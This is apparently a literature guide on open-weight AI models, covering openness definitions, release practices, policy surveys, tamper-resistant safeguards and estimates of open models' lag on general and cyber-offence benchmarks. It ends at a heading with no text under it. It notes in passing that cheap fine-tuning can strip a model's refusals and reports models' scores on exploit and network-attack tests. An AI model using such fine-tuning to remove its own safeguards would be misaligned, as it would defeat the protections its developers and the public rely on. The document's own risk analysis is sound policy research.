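# Open-Weight AI Models: A Guide to the Literature on Capabilities, Risks and Policy

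## What open-weight models are and how they differ from open source

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download, run and modify. The best-known examples are language models such as Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, OpenAI's gpt-oss and the models of the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Other developers, including Anthropic, keep their weights on their own servers and sell access, as OpenAI does with its strongest systems. *AI Openness* (2025), a primer for policymakers from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), reports that open-weight models made up about 55% of the generative models that cloud companies offered commercially in April 2025. People disagree about whether developers should keep publishing weights as models grow more capable, and much of the disagreement depends on what exactly a developer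 gives away.

### Weights, and what it takes to run them

A language model is a fixed sequence of calculations containing a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words), and each token becomes a list of numbers. Successive layers multiply these lists by tables of weights, and the last layer produces a probability for every possible next token. The weights start out random. During training, a program measures how far the predictions are from the actual next token and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, repeating this over trillions of tokens.

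The code that runs the finished weights is comparatively simple. The OECD observes that someone who has the weights and the model's architecture can write that code themselves or have a chatbot write it. Code without weights is much less useful, because an outsider would have to repeat the training, and few organisations have the computing power to do that.

Memory is the first obstacle to running a large model. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, which take up 810 GB at two bytes each. An NVIDIA H100, a standard data-centre processor, holds 80 GB. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculated that loading the model takes eleven H100s and handling texts of the full permitted length takes twelve, at a cost of about $300,000 before servers and electricity. Rounding each weight to one byte, a technique called quantization, cuts this to eight processors and $200,000,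 though it can reduce performance somewhat.

Models vary widely around that figure. According to OpenAI figures quoted by the programmer Willison (2025) in *OpenAI's new open weight (Apache 2) models are really good*, the larger gpt-oss model runs on a single 80 GB processor and the smaller one runs in 16 GB of memory, which many laptops have. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights and takes up 1.56 TB, as Willison (2026) reported in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, so the weights alone would fill about twenty H100s. It is a "mixture of experts" model, which uses only 16 of its 896 blocks for each token, as Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* explains. This reduces calculation but saves little memory, since any block may be needed for the next token.

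Solaiman and colleagues therefore separate availability from accessibility. A model can be free for anyone to download even if most people who want to run it can't. Many people instead pay a provider to run the model for them. On the day Moonshot published K3's weights, Willison found seven providers selling access through the marketplace OpenRouter. An open-weight model can thus be a hosted service, as closed models are, but its developer has no monopoly on hosting it.

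Anyone who has the weights can also change them. Fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour by training it further on a smaller set of data, such as a few thousand legal questions with good answers. According to the same study's figures, adjusting every weight of Llama 3.1 405B needs 3.25 TB of memory. This is roughly four times what the weights alone occupy, because the computer must also store corrections and running records.

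Cheaper methods leave most of the model alone. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the original table of weights W stays fixed and training produces only an addition to it, the product of two thin tables:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B and A are only eight numbers wide, they hold 65,536 in total, or 0.4% as many. The result may be somewhat worse than full fine-tuning, but having so few numbers to train explains why modified versions, or derivative models, multiply so fast. *Rethinking the Open-source AI Debate*, a 2026 paper from the American Action Forum, a think tank, put the number built on Qwen alone at more than 113,000. The same method can be used to teach a model legal terminology or to stop it refusing dangerous requests.

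### Degrees of release

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sorted the releases of 2018 to 2022 into six levels:

1. *Fully closed.* Nobody outside the developer can use the system. Google's image generator Imagen was an example.
2. *Gradual or staged.* The developer widens access in steps and studies the risks in between, as OpenAI did with GPT-2.
3. *Hosted.* Users send inputs through a web page or chat window and get outputs back, as with Midjourney.
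4. *Cloud-based or API access.* Other programs can query the model through an interface, and sometimes fine-tune it on the developer's terms. GPT-3 started here.
5. *Downloadable.* The weights leave the developer's servers, but other components, such as the training data, may not.
6. *Fully open.* Everything is public, training data included. EleutherAI, a research collective, released GPT-J this way.

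The second level is an odd fit because it describes a path over time, while the others describe a state. Solaiman notes that GPT-2 might now count as downloadable. The rest of the ordering holds up well. Moving toward the open end makes outside audit and research easier but makes misuse harder to control.

The biggest difference is between the fourth and fifth levels. Every query to a hosted model passes through computers the developer controls, so the developer can log or filter the query, suspend the user's account, or quickly replace the model. A downloaded model runs without connecting to the developer's computers.

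With gated download, the developer releases the weights only to approved applicants. Solaiman judged this unreliable as a technical mechanism because a recipient can send the files to someone else, though it still creates some barrier. A gated model is not open-weight in the strict sense, but one leak can make it open-weight in effect.

### Why "open source" fits badly

The term "open source" was coined for software in 1998. A program is either open source or not, depending on whether its licence gives everyone the source code, allows modified versions and sets no limits on who may use the program or for what. The OECD calls the term "a misleading legacy" when applied to AI, chiefly because no single part of a model corresponds to source code. A developer can publish the code for training a model without the code for running it, or the reverse. The weights are numbers produced by training,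 and licences written for code do not directly apply to them. In a law review article, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) also treat computing power and system prompts (standing instructions placed ahead of the user's text) as separate elements of openness.

The Open Source Initiative, the body that maintains the software definition, nonetheless adapted it in October 2024. Its Open Source AI Definition asks for four freedoms: to use the system for any purpose, to study it, to modify it and to share it. To make them real, a developer must provide three things under suitable terms:

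- the weights and other parameters;
- the complete code used to train and run the system, including the code that filtered the data;
- enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* does not require developers to release training data they cannot share, and this is the main point of contention. The questions and answers attached to the definition defend this by saying that practitioners do not necessarily need the original data to modify a trained model. That seems right, as fine-tuning shows, but the defence is weaker for the freedom to study. A description of the data is not enough to check what a model memorised or whether its training data included test questions. RedMonk's *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights*, by a firm of software industry analysts, accepts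 both sides' arguments, that no one can independently replicate a model without its data and that data licensing is complicated and the datasets are enormous.

*The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024), the Linux Foundation's alternative, grades releases into three classes. It distinguishes completeness (how many of 17 components a developer publishes) from openness (whether each component's licence is free of restrictions). Class III, the lowest, requires the architecture, the final weights and basic documentation. Class II adds the code for training, running and testing the model. Class I adds the training data, the code that prepared them and intermediate versions of the weights. A restrictive licence on any required component disqualifies a release from that class. The classes do not match the Open Source Initiative's definition exactly, since that definition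 requires data-filtering code, which the framework requires only for Class I.

The newest definitions come from the digital ministers of the G7 (2026), who proposed four non-binding tiers on 29 May 2026. The top two are "open source AI" with and without full training data. Below them, "open weights AI" means weights and the code to run them under an open-source licence, and "weights available AI" means the same materials under a licence that restricts use. This definition of "open weights" is narrower than the usual meaning of "open-weight", which the OECD applies to any foundation model (a model adaptable to many tasks) with publicly downloadable weights, whatever the licence. The broader sense is more useful for questions of risk, because licence terms do not change what a person who has the weights can technically do with them.

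### Hard cases

| Model | Licence | Public besides the weights | Open source under the 2024 definition? | G7 tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Meta's own, with restrictions | Fine-tuning scripts | No | Weights available |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot's own, with commercial conditions | Technical report, code to run it | No | Weights available |
| gpt-oss | Apache 2.0 | Model card, code to run it | No | Open weights |
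| DeepSeek-R1 | MIT | Technical report, part of the training code | No | Open weights |
| OLMo, Pythia | Open | Training data and training code | Yes | Open source with open data |

The licences for Llama and Kimi K3 are enough to disqualify both models as open source. K3's terms require large companies that sell access to models to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. Willison credits Moonshot with never calling the licence "open source" in its own materials.

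gpt-oss, DeepSeek-R1 and the Qwen models under Apache 2.0 have standard open-source licences, but they fall short of open source because of how little is released beyond the weights. Outsiders can use, alter and resell these models but cannot retrace how they were made. Slides from the OSPO Alliance (2025), a network for open-source offices in organisations, list Llama, IBM's Granite and Mixtral, from the French company Mistral, among the models that do not qualify as open source. They give Pythia, from EleutherAI, and OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, as examples of models that do.

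BLOOM, a multilingual model built by more than a thousand researchers, shows how much standards of openness can differ. Solaiman placed it at the fully open end of the gradient, since its makers worked in public from the datasets onwards. White and colleagues classify it as "source-available" rather than open, because its licence forbids certain uses.

RedMonk applied the G7 tiers to a sample of 68 models in 2026. Of the 40 that were not closed, half fell in the open-weights tier and half in the weights-available tier, and none reached either open-source tier. RedMonk left out OLMo and Pythia, which it considered uncompetitive with the rest, so the result shows only that open-source AI was missing among the stronger models.

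### Why a release is final

A developer can release a closed model's weights later, but cannot recall them once others have downloaded them. Deleting the files from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, leaves every downloaded copy working, and a corrected version helps only those who choose to install it. White and colleagues list five properties that distinguish open models: wider access, easier customisation, the ability to run and adapt a model locally, the inability to withdraw access, and the inability to monitor use.

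The OECD's primer says only that removing a released model, or adding safeguards afterwards, "may prove challenging". The OECD's later commentary, *AI openness*, says that control over use is effectively lost. The stronger wording is accurate for downloaded copies. Some influence remains over the largest models, because few customers could run them without a commercial host, and hosts can stop offering them. Hosts have almost no such influence over a model that fits on a laptop.

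A developer can release withheld weights later but cannot take back released ones, which is a reason to wait whenever better evidence about a model's dangers is on its way. But society forgoes benefits while weights stay private, and the primer recommends that developers take this into account. Permanence also appeals to users. Solaiman and colleagues list among the benefits of local hosting that the user keeps the same version of the model, which no outside party can change or take away.

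### Main releases, 2019 to 2026

OpenAI took this asymmetry seriously when it released GPT-2 in 2019. It published the model in four sizes over nine months, smallest first, while it and outside partners studied possible harms. A staged release like this depends on keeping the unreleased weights private. Solaiman recounts that in 2022 Stability AI opened hosted access to its image generator, Stable Diffusion, ahead of a planned release of the weights, but the weights leaked 12 days later. In early 2023 Meta offered the weights of LLaMA to researchers who applied, and within about a week a copy was circulating on public file-sharing networks. That July Meta made the weights of its successor, Llama 2, generally available under Meta's own licence.

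In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers, under the permissive MIT licence. DeepSeek also released smaller models trained on R1's outputs, a technique called distillation. Some can run on a personal computer. On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, an open-weight model in two sizes. It was the company's first open language model since GPT-2, according to Goldman (2025) in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*.

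Moonshot AI offered Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. This was broadly a staged release, but the interval was eleven days, compared with nine months for GPT-2, and Moonshot said it was using the time to settle technical details with the companies that would host the model.

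## How the literature is organised

Developers can't recall model weights once they release them, so much of the literature on open-weight models concerns what developers should know before release. Machine-learning researchers, governance specialists, economists, lawyers, companies and governments contribute to it, and they differ in what they accept as proof. They also use "safety" to refer to different problems, which makes some of their disagreements look bigger than they are and hides others.

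### What each strand counts as evidence

Machine-learning papers on safeguards rely on experiments. A researcher fine-tunes a model on harmful examples, or alters it some other way, and records how much effort it takes before the model gives dangerous answers. Anyone with the weights can repeat the test. The weakness is that inventors often test their own defences. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that papers on defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, while in tests by other teams the best result was resistance to several hundred fine-tuning steps. One step can process many examples, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the outside tests deserve more weight.

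Risk and governance reports mostly assemble other people's findings and add expert judgement. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, shows how much the choice of subject affects that judgement by comparing two reports on AI and biological weapons. The US National Academies looked at specialised biological design tools, while the RAND Corporation looked mainly at general language models. Both concluded that AI could not yet automate the whole process and that an attacker would still need substantial expertise, but RAND presented the danger as much more pressing.

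The same report makes a weak inference of its own. Anthropic had flagged its closed model Opus 4 as potentially carrying a high risk of helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's open-weight R1 scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks in July 2025, and Özcan and colleagues call the two "functionally similar", though they admit that Anthropic had not disclosed its tests. A higher general score can't show that R1 posed the same weapons risk.

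Economic studies measure downloads, derivative models, prices and contributions to national income. The American Action Forum's tally of models built on Qwen, for example, shows that people adopt and modify Qwen, but not how much they gain from it. Legal scholars such as Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma study licences, statutes and definitions, which establish what people are allowed to do with a model but not how they use it.

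Company statements are often the only account of what happened before a release, and outsiders can seldom check them. Meta, for instance, published no assessment of Llama 4 against the company's own safety framework, according to Özcan and colleagues. Such omissions are hard to interpret. Casper and colleagues, who audited developers' documents, warn that a safeguard may exist even if nobody mentions it.

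Policy commentary tends to argue from incidents. A piece in Tech Policy Press calls for the US government's AI risk reviews to include open-weight models, while conceding that some of the most disturbing recent cases involved agents running on closed models. Such cases support testing capable models of both kinds, but they don't show how much extra harm publishing the weights would cause.

### Eight surveys and their questions

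Eight surveys cover most of the subject. The earliest, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), is by Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, a large group centred on the Centre for the Governance of AI. Elizabeth Seger then wrote *Open Horizons* (2024) for the think tank Demos, in partnership with Mozilla. In the same year, Srikumar, Chang and colleagues wrote *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* for Partnership on AI, a non-profit. The value chain is the series of organisations that build, host, adapt and deploy a model.

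*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) reports on the Columbia Convening, a meeting of more than 45 researchers and practitioners that Mozilla and Columbia University hosted in San Francisco in November 2024. The hosts had earlier coordinated an open letter that called openness "an antidote not a poison", so the meeting began from a position sympathetic to openness. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* is an August 2025 blog post by a government body that tests advanced models. The set also includes the OECD's primer, *Beyond the Binary* and the paper by Casper and colleagues.

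| Survey | Main question | How it divides the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Seger and colleagues, 2023 | Should developers open-source highly capable models, or pursue the same aims another way? | Risks, benefits, alternatives |
| Seger, 2024 | Which approaches lie between fully open and fully closed? | Technical and policy approaches |
| Srikumar and colleagues, 2024 | Who along the value chain can reduce risk, and how? | Links in the chain and the goal of each measure |
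| François and colleagues, 2025 | Which safety tools do people building on open models need? | Type of hazard, then stage of work after training |
| OECD, 2025 | What does openness mean for AI, and what should policymakers weigh? | Terms, trends, benefits and risks |
| Özcan and colleagues, 2025 | Under what conditions should developers release advanced models? | Jurisdictions, then groups of actors |
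| UK AI Security Institute, 2025 | What can reduce the risks of increasingly capable open-weight systems? | Measures inside the model, around it, or in procedures |
| Casper and colleagues, 2026 | Which safeguards specific to open weights need more research? | Five stages of a model's life |

These questions lead to different answers even where the facts are the same. Papers differ, for example, on content filters, which are separate programs that check what goes into a model and what comes out. François and colleagues devote much of their work to filters because they write for developers building products. Casper and colleagues exclude them because anyone who has the weights can run the model without the filter. Both choices make sense, since a hospital has no reason to remove a filter it added to its own chatbot, but somebody seeking help with a weapon does. The UK AI Security Institute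 includes filters and says that users can trivially disable them, but recommends them against accidents and unsophisticated misuse.

The Institute is also unusual in ranking its options. It rates curating the training data and giving auditors full access to the model before release among the most important. It describes its ratings as the "best guess" of its technical researchers, so they are informed opinion.

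### What Casper and colleagues' comparison shows

Casper and colleagues sort technical safeguards into five categories:

- curating the training data, so that the model never learns some harmful material;
- training the model to resist tampering, including "unlearning", which tries to remove knowledge from a trained model;
- testing models after deliberate tampering;
- deploying a model in stages;
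- model provenance, meaning methods for identifying a model and tracing which earlier model it came from.

They then mark which categories each of four earlier surveys covers. Seger (2024), Srikumar and colleagues, and the UK AI Security Institute cover all five. François and colleagues cover only the first two.

This agreement doesn't independently confirm that these five categories are the right ones, because Casper and colleagues based theirs partly on the same four surveys. Their co-authors include Seger, four people from the UK AI Security Institute, and Kevin Klyman, who also worked on the Columbia paper. The comparison is still useful as an index to the literature.

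A tick also doesn't show how thoroughly a topic is covered. François and colleagues get one for tamper-resistant training, yet their table of content-safety tools has only one short entry on it, for a method called Tampering Attack Resistance. They get another for data curation, although they mostly set aside work done before a model's main training ends. They get a cross for staged release because their survey is for people who build on models that other companies have already released, and those people can't stage the release. Their cross for provenance is debatable, since they list a collection of hashes, which are digital fingerprints of files, for models known to generate sexual images of children. Hashes are a crude way to identify a model, and altering the file defeats them.

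The meaning of "staged deployment" varies somewhat across the literature. The UK AI Security Institute uses it to mean a gradual release like GPT-2's. Casper and colleagues concentrate on methods such as keeping some of a model's layers on the developer's server, or making a model run only on approved hardware. They acknowledge that these aren't open-weight releases in the usual sense, though they could precede one. They leave out ordinary beta testing because it raises no open technical problem.

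Their taxonomy deliberately covers only safeguards that use methods from machine-learning research, apply to open-weight releases and are not trivial to disable. They list thirteen subjects the paper does not cover. Five are technical, including ordinary safety training, content moderation and tests that use only a model's inputs and outputs. Six are non-technical: acceptable-use policies, documentation, checks on customers' identities, incident reporting, monitoring of misuse, and withdrawing or replacing dangerous models. The last two are governance and efforts to speed up beneficial open models.

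The citations beside these thirteen subjects distinguish the four surveys better than the ticks do. Casper and colleagues cite Seger (2024) for twelve of the subjects. They cite Srikumar and colleagues for eight and the other two surveys for six each, and they don't cite François and colleagues for any of the six non-technical measures. Seger (2024) therefore looks like the broadest of the four, at least by this count.

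Keeping the weights private is another option, but it has no category of its own among the five stages. The UK AI Security Institute lists it as a strategy for high-risk systems. Tests on tampered models can inform the decision to withhold weights, but someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

### The position of the International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published in February, is the closest thing to an agreed international statement. The series began after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. More than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. The panel gave only technical feedback, so the report doesn't commit those governments to anything.

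The report accepts the main claims of both sides. Open weights let researchers and poorer organisations study and adapt models they could never afford to train, for example to serve languages that commercial developers neglect. Users can also keep sensitive data on their own machines. However, developers lose control of a model once they release it, and malicious users can easily remove its safeguards.

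Bengio and colleagues say that for models "not capable enough to be dangerous", the benefits of open release "may outweigh" the additional risk, depending on the decision-maker's risk tolerance. This is a modest claim, since such models pose little risk to begin with, and it does not cover models that are capable enough to be dangerous. Anyone who quotes it without the condition makes it look like a general endorsement of open release.

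The report says that it makes no specific policy recommendations, but its chapter on open weights comes close to one. It says that, to avoid catastrophic harm, developers should not release such models without evaluating the risks, and that the evaluation should account for people fine-tuning away the protections. The chapter explains that this is difficult because capabilities develop unpredictably and because it is hard to estimate a release's "marginal risk", the risk it adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose.

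The report's 2026 edition concentrates on risks at the frontier and drops bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2025 edition covered. Several of its contributors also wrote the surveys above, including Bengio, Seger, Bommasani and Casper, who all worked on the paper by Casper and colleagues. Findings can therefore look better supported than they are. For example, the report and the UK AI Security Institute both state that filtering training data protects against malicious fine-tuning about ten times better than defences added later. The Institute attributes this result to a single collaboration with EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, and the report's figure probably comes from the same study.

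### Where the strands fail to meet

To decide well whether to release a model, one would need to compare the expected benefit with the expected additional harm on a common scale. No strand of the literature provides both estimates. Safety researchers count fine-tuning steps or dangerous answers. They usually mention innovation, access and decentralised power as benefits, but don't measure them in their experiments. Showing that a safeguard survives 500 fine-tuning steps doesn't establish how many crimes it prevents or what legitimate users lose because of it.

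The economic evidence has the opposite gap. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of what open-weight models contribute to the economy, so they turn to related fields. They cite a European Commission estimate that open science adds €65–95 billion a year to the EU's output, and a study that puts the long-run contribution of open-source software at about 2.2% of national income. Neither figure measures AI models or includes the cost of their misuse, so neither should be weighed directly against a safety result. Open-source software is also an imperfect guide to open-weight models, since a typical program does not give its user general help with dangerous tasks.

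Both gaps exist because nobody collects figures on how people use downloaded models. Casper and colleagues point out that this hampers cost-benefit analysis as well as research on risk. Download counts are not a substitute, because one download may serve thousands of people and another may sit unused. Better methods for tracing derivative models would help, but they would reveal more about where a model had spread than about how people used it.

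The strands also consider different kinds of users. François and colleagues study unintended harm and deliberate misuse by people with little skill. They criticise the debate over openness for focusing on malicious actors and neglecting careless deployment, such as the use of medical transcription tools that invent parts of a patient's record. Research on tampering assumes an adversary willing to retrain the model. A safeguard that an expert can remove can still be useful to a hospital, but evidence that filters work well in products is not enough to show that a model is safe to publish.

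Legal and technical research on open-weight models overlaps only in places. Licences that forbid military use can be hard to enforce, and Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that people used Meta's models for Chinese military purposes despite such a ban. Legal terms also affect safety research. Casper and colleagues report that some major developers of open-weight models offer researchers no consistent legal protection for good-faith safety testing, and that some impose terms that obstruct it. Technical methods for establishing which model another was derived from could help developers enforce their licences.

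### Where to start reading

The best starting point depends on the question:

- *What does "open" mean?* The OECD primer, then the Open Source Initiative's definition.
- *Should developers release very capable models?* The open-weight chapter of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which is short and recent. Seger and colleagues examine the alternatives at greater length, but they wrote in 2023, before DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss.
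- *How much risk does a release add?* Kapoor and colleagues (2024), whom Casper and colleagues cite on the uncertainty about added risk compared with closed models.
- *What can anyone do about the risks?* The UK AI Security Institute's post for a quick overview, then Seger (2024) for breadth.
- *Who should do it?* Srikumar and colleagues.
- *Which technical problems remain unsolved?* Casper and colleagues, who set out sixteen.
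- *Which tools exist for someone building a product?* François and colleagues, bearing in mind that they updated their text in April 2025.
- *How do governments differ?* *Beyond the Binary*, for the position in mid-2025. Özcan and colleagues posted it again as a preprint in February 2026, so citations may carry the later year, but the text is dated 30 July 2025, just before OpenAI released gpt-oss.

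## How far open models trail closed ones

Arguments about release often assume that open-weight models will catch up with today's best closed models after some known delay. If the delay is a year, defenders have a year to prepare before open models can do what closed models do now. Most estimates published in 2026 fall between four and eight months, and much of that spread comes from which tests they use and how they calculate the delay.

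### Lag and score gap

Capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of performance and an open-weight model reaching it. A score gap is the difference in points between two models on the same test. Either can change without the other. If closed developers speed up and open ones follow the same path some months later, the score gap widens while the lag stays constant. If everybody stops releasing models, the lag keeps growing but the score gap doesn't change.

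yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, uses a simple rule. Take an open model's score on the Intelligence Index, a composite of hard benchmarks from the company Artificial Analysis, then find the earliest date on which any closed model scored at least as well. In a snapshot from 17 June 2026, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier. But the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, already stood at 60. GLM-5.2 was therefore 3.4 months behind by one measure and nine points behind by the other, and neither number tells you when an open model will score 60.

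### Turning points into months

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, published enough of its method for readers to follow the conversion step by step. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks covering cyber security, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

Averaging the percentages would treat an easy question and a hard one alike, so CAISI borrowed a technique from school testing called item response theory. Each model gets an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and a statistical fit chooses the values that best reproduce the observed successes and failures. On CAISI's published scale, where 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten, the probability that a model solves a task is

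p = 1 / (1 + 10^((δ − θ)/400))

DeepSeek V4 scored 800, give or take 28. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released one day earlier, scored 1,260. This score gap of 460 points multiplies the odds of success by about 14, so on a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

CAISI estimated DeepSeek V4's lag by finding the first American model to perform about as well. This was GPT-5, released in August 2025, which puts DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind.

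DeepSeek's own technical report suggests a gap of about two months. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 looked about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were roughly two months old. CAISI's estimate of eight months, based on its own set of benchmarks, is more credible because CAISI committed to that set in advance.

The dependence on the benchmark is easier to see in individual scores. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives these success rates, in per cent:

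| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 (open) | DeepSeek V4 Pro (open) | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school mathematics) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software faults) | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| CTF-Archive Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 39.3 | 32 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
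| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |

GLM-5.2 roughly matches Opus 4.8 on the science questions, but on PortBench it scores little more than half as high as GPT-5.5. The mathematics scores are of almost no use for comparing the models because all of them are near the maximum.

### What the estimates measure

The most quoted estimates come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025, it estimated that open models had trailed closed ones by an average of three months, or about seven index points, since January 2023. For 1 January to 28 May 2026, it found a lag of four months and eight points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11 points.

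Epoch compares those eight points to the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released these models eight and a half months apart, which suggests a lag about twice as long as the one Epoch reports. Epoch's figure is lower partly because it uses a lenient rule for deciding when an open model has caught up. Epoch resamples its benchmark results many times and recalculates the index each time. An open model counts as level with an older closed one if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of these recalculations. If Epoch had required the open model's best estimate to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag would have been six months.

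The lag also depends on where the count starts. Epoch says it counts from the last day on which the best closed model was not significantly better than the open one, whereas CAISI counts from the release of the closed model that the open one matches. If that closed model led the field for three months, Epoch's starting point can make the lag three months shorter. But Epoch also averages over every day in the period, which raises its figure because the lag grows during weeks when no new open model appears. CAISI measures only once, at the open model's release, when the lag is smallest.

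CAISI also compares Chinese models with American ones, and some Chinese models are closed. This matters little when the leading Chinese model is open, as DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2 were. CAISI estimates that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. That six-month lag equals Epoch's stricter figure.

In September 2026, Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, used a different method to estimate the gap at 4.4 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. It used data from the research group METR on the length of tasks, measured in human working time, that models can complete with a 50% success rate. Mozilla also calculated that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates held, open models would soon overtake closed ones, which is a good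 reason to be wary of extrapolating from these trends. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy.

Some papers still cite a lag of 6 to 12 months, which was a reasonable description of some earlier evidence. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that open models took more than a year to match GPT-4 on a machine-learning benchmark called WeirdML, and that Meta's Llama 3 405B was the first to do so. OpenAI's o1-preview introduced reasoning models, and the first really capable open one, DeepSeek-R1, followed four months later. The old range still overlaps with CAISI's findings, but anyone who cites it for 2026 should say which test it comes from.

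### Cyber security

Cyber security has the most detailed lag estimates. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published its first public comparison, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It reports two kinds of test, which produce different estimates of the lag.

The first kind consists of 70 separate tasks, such as finding a weakness in a program or breaking a cipher. They span four levels of difficulty, from tasks for a technically minded beginner to tasks that call for over ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task. At every level, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier.

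In the second kind of test, the model attacks a simulated company network on its own. One network, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path that would take a human expert around 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't at the cyber frontier even when it was new. The Institute's headline figure of "4 to 7 months" therefore fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4, which lagged by more than seven months on this network.

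UK AISI regards the network result as weaker evidence because it tested models on fewer networks than separate tasks. A model could also stall at a given step either because it lacked a particular hacking skill or because it lost its way in a long task. The Institute didn't tune its set-up to get the most out of the open models, so it may slightly underestimate them. It compares the result with the lag of 6 to 10 months it found in internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025. It also cautions against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from these results.

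GLM-5.2 also matched Opus 4.6 in CAISI's cyber tests. The two institutes used different tasks, so the agreement between their results supports the four-month figure for short exercises.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 then set a new record for open models but remained far behind the leading closed ones. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two benchmarks, The Last Ones and ExploitBench. ExploitBench contains 41 vulnerabilities in Chrome's JavaScript engine and gives models partial credit for each stage of building a working attack. K3 scored 32% on it, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported an average of 76.2% for the leading American models.

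The gap is larger than the average suggests at the last and most dangerous stage, running any code the attacker likes on the target. K3 reached this stage for none of the 41 vulnerabilities, while the leading models reached it for 20 on average. On the simulated network, K3 got to step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leaders. K3 did complete the attack in one run out of ten, but the network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The institutes did not convert any of these results into a lag in months, and they based their estimate of K3's overall cyber ability on ExploitBench alone.

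By October the leading open model on cyber was GLM-5.3. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reports for Epoch that it matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier on a cyber-only version of the index. This suggests that the four-month result was at the low end of estimates of the lag, but it doesn't show that the lag grew over the summer, since UK AISI and Epoch used different tests. UK AISI had warned that it could not predict whether open models would reproduce the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026, one of the largest since it began testing in 2023.

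| Published | Source | Compared on | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2025 | Epoch AI | General index, Jan 2023 to Oct 2025 | 3 months |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, nine benchmarks | About 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General index, Jan to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2, general ability | About 6 months |
| July 2026 | UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber | 4 to 7 months |
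| Sept 2026 | Mozilla, via Tom's Hardware | Length of task | 4.4 months |
| Oct 2026 | Barry | GLM-5.3, cyber | 6 to 7 months |

The lag may differ for other skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, includes a September 2026 test in which models had to reason about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Open models trailed by about seven months, but the sample was small, with 60 photographs of three pieces of furniture.

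### Where the leading models stand

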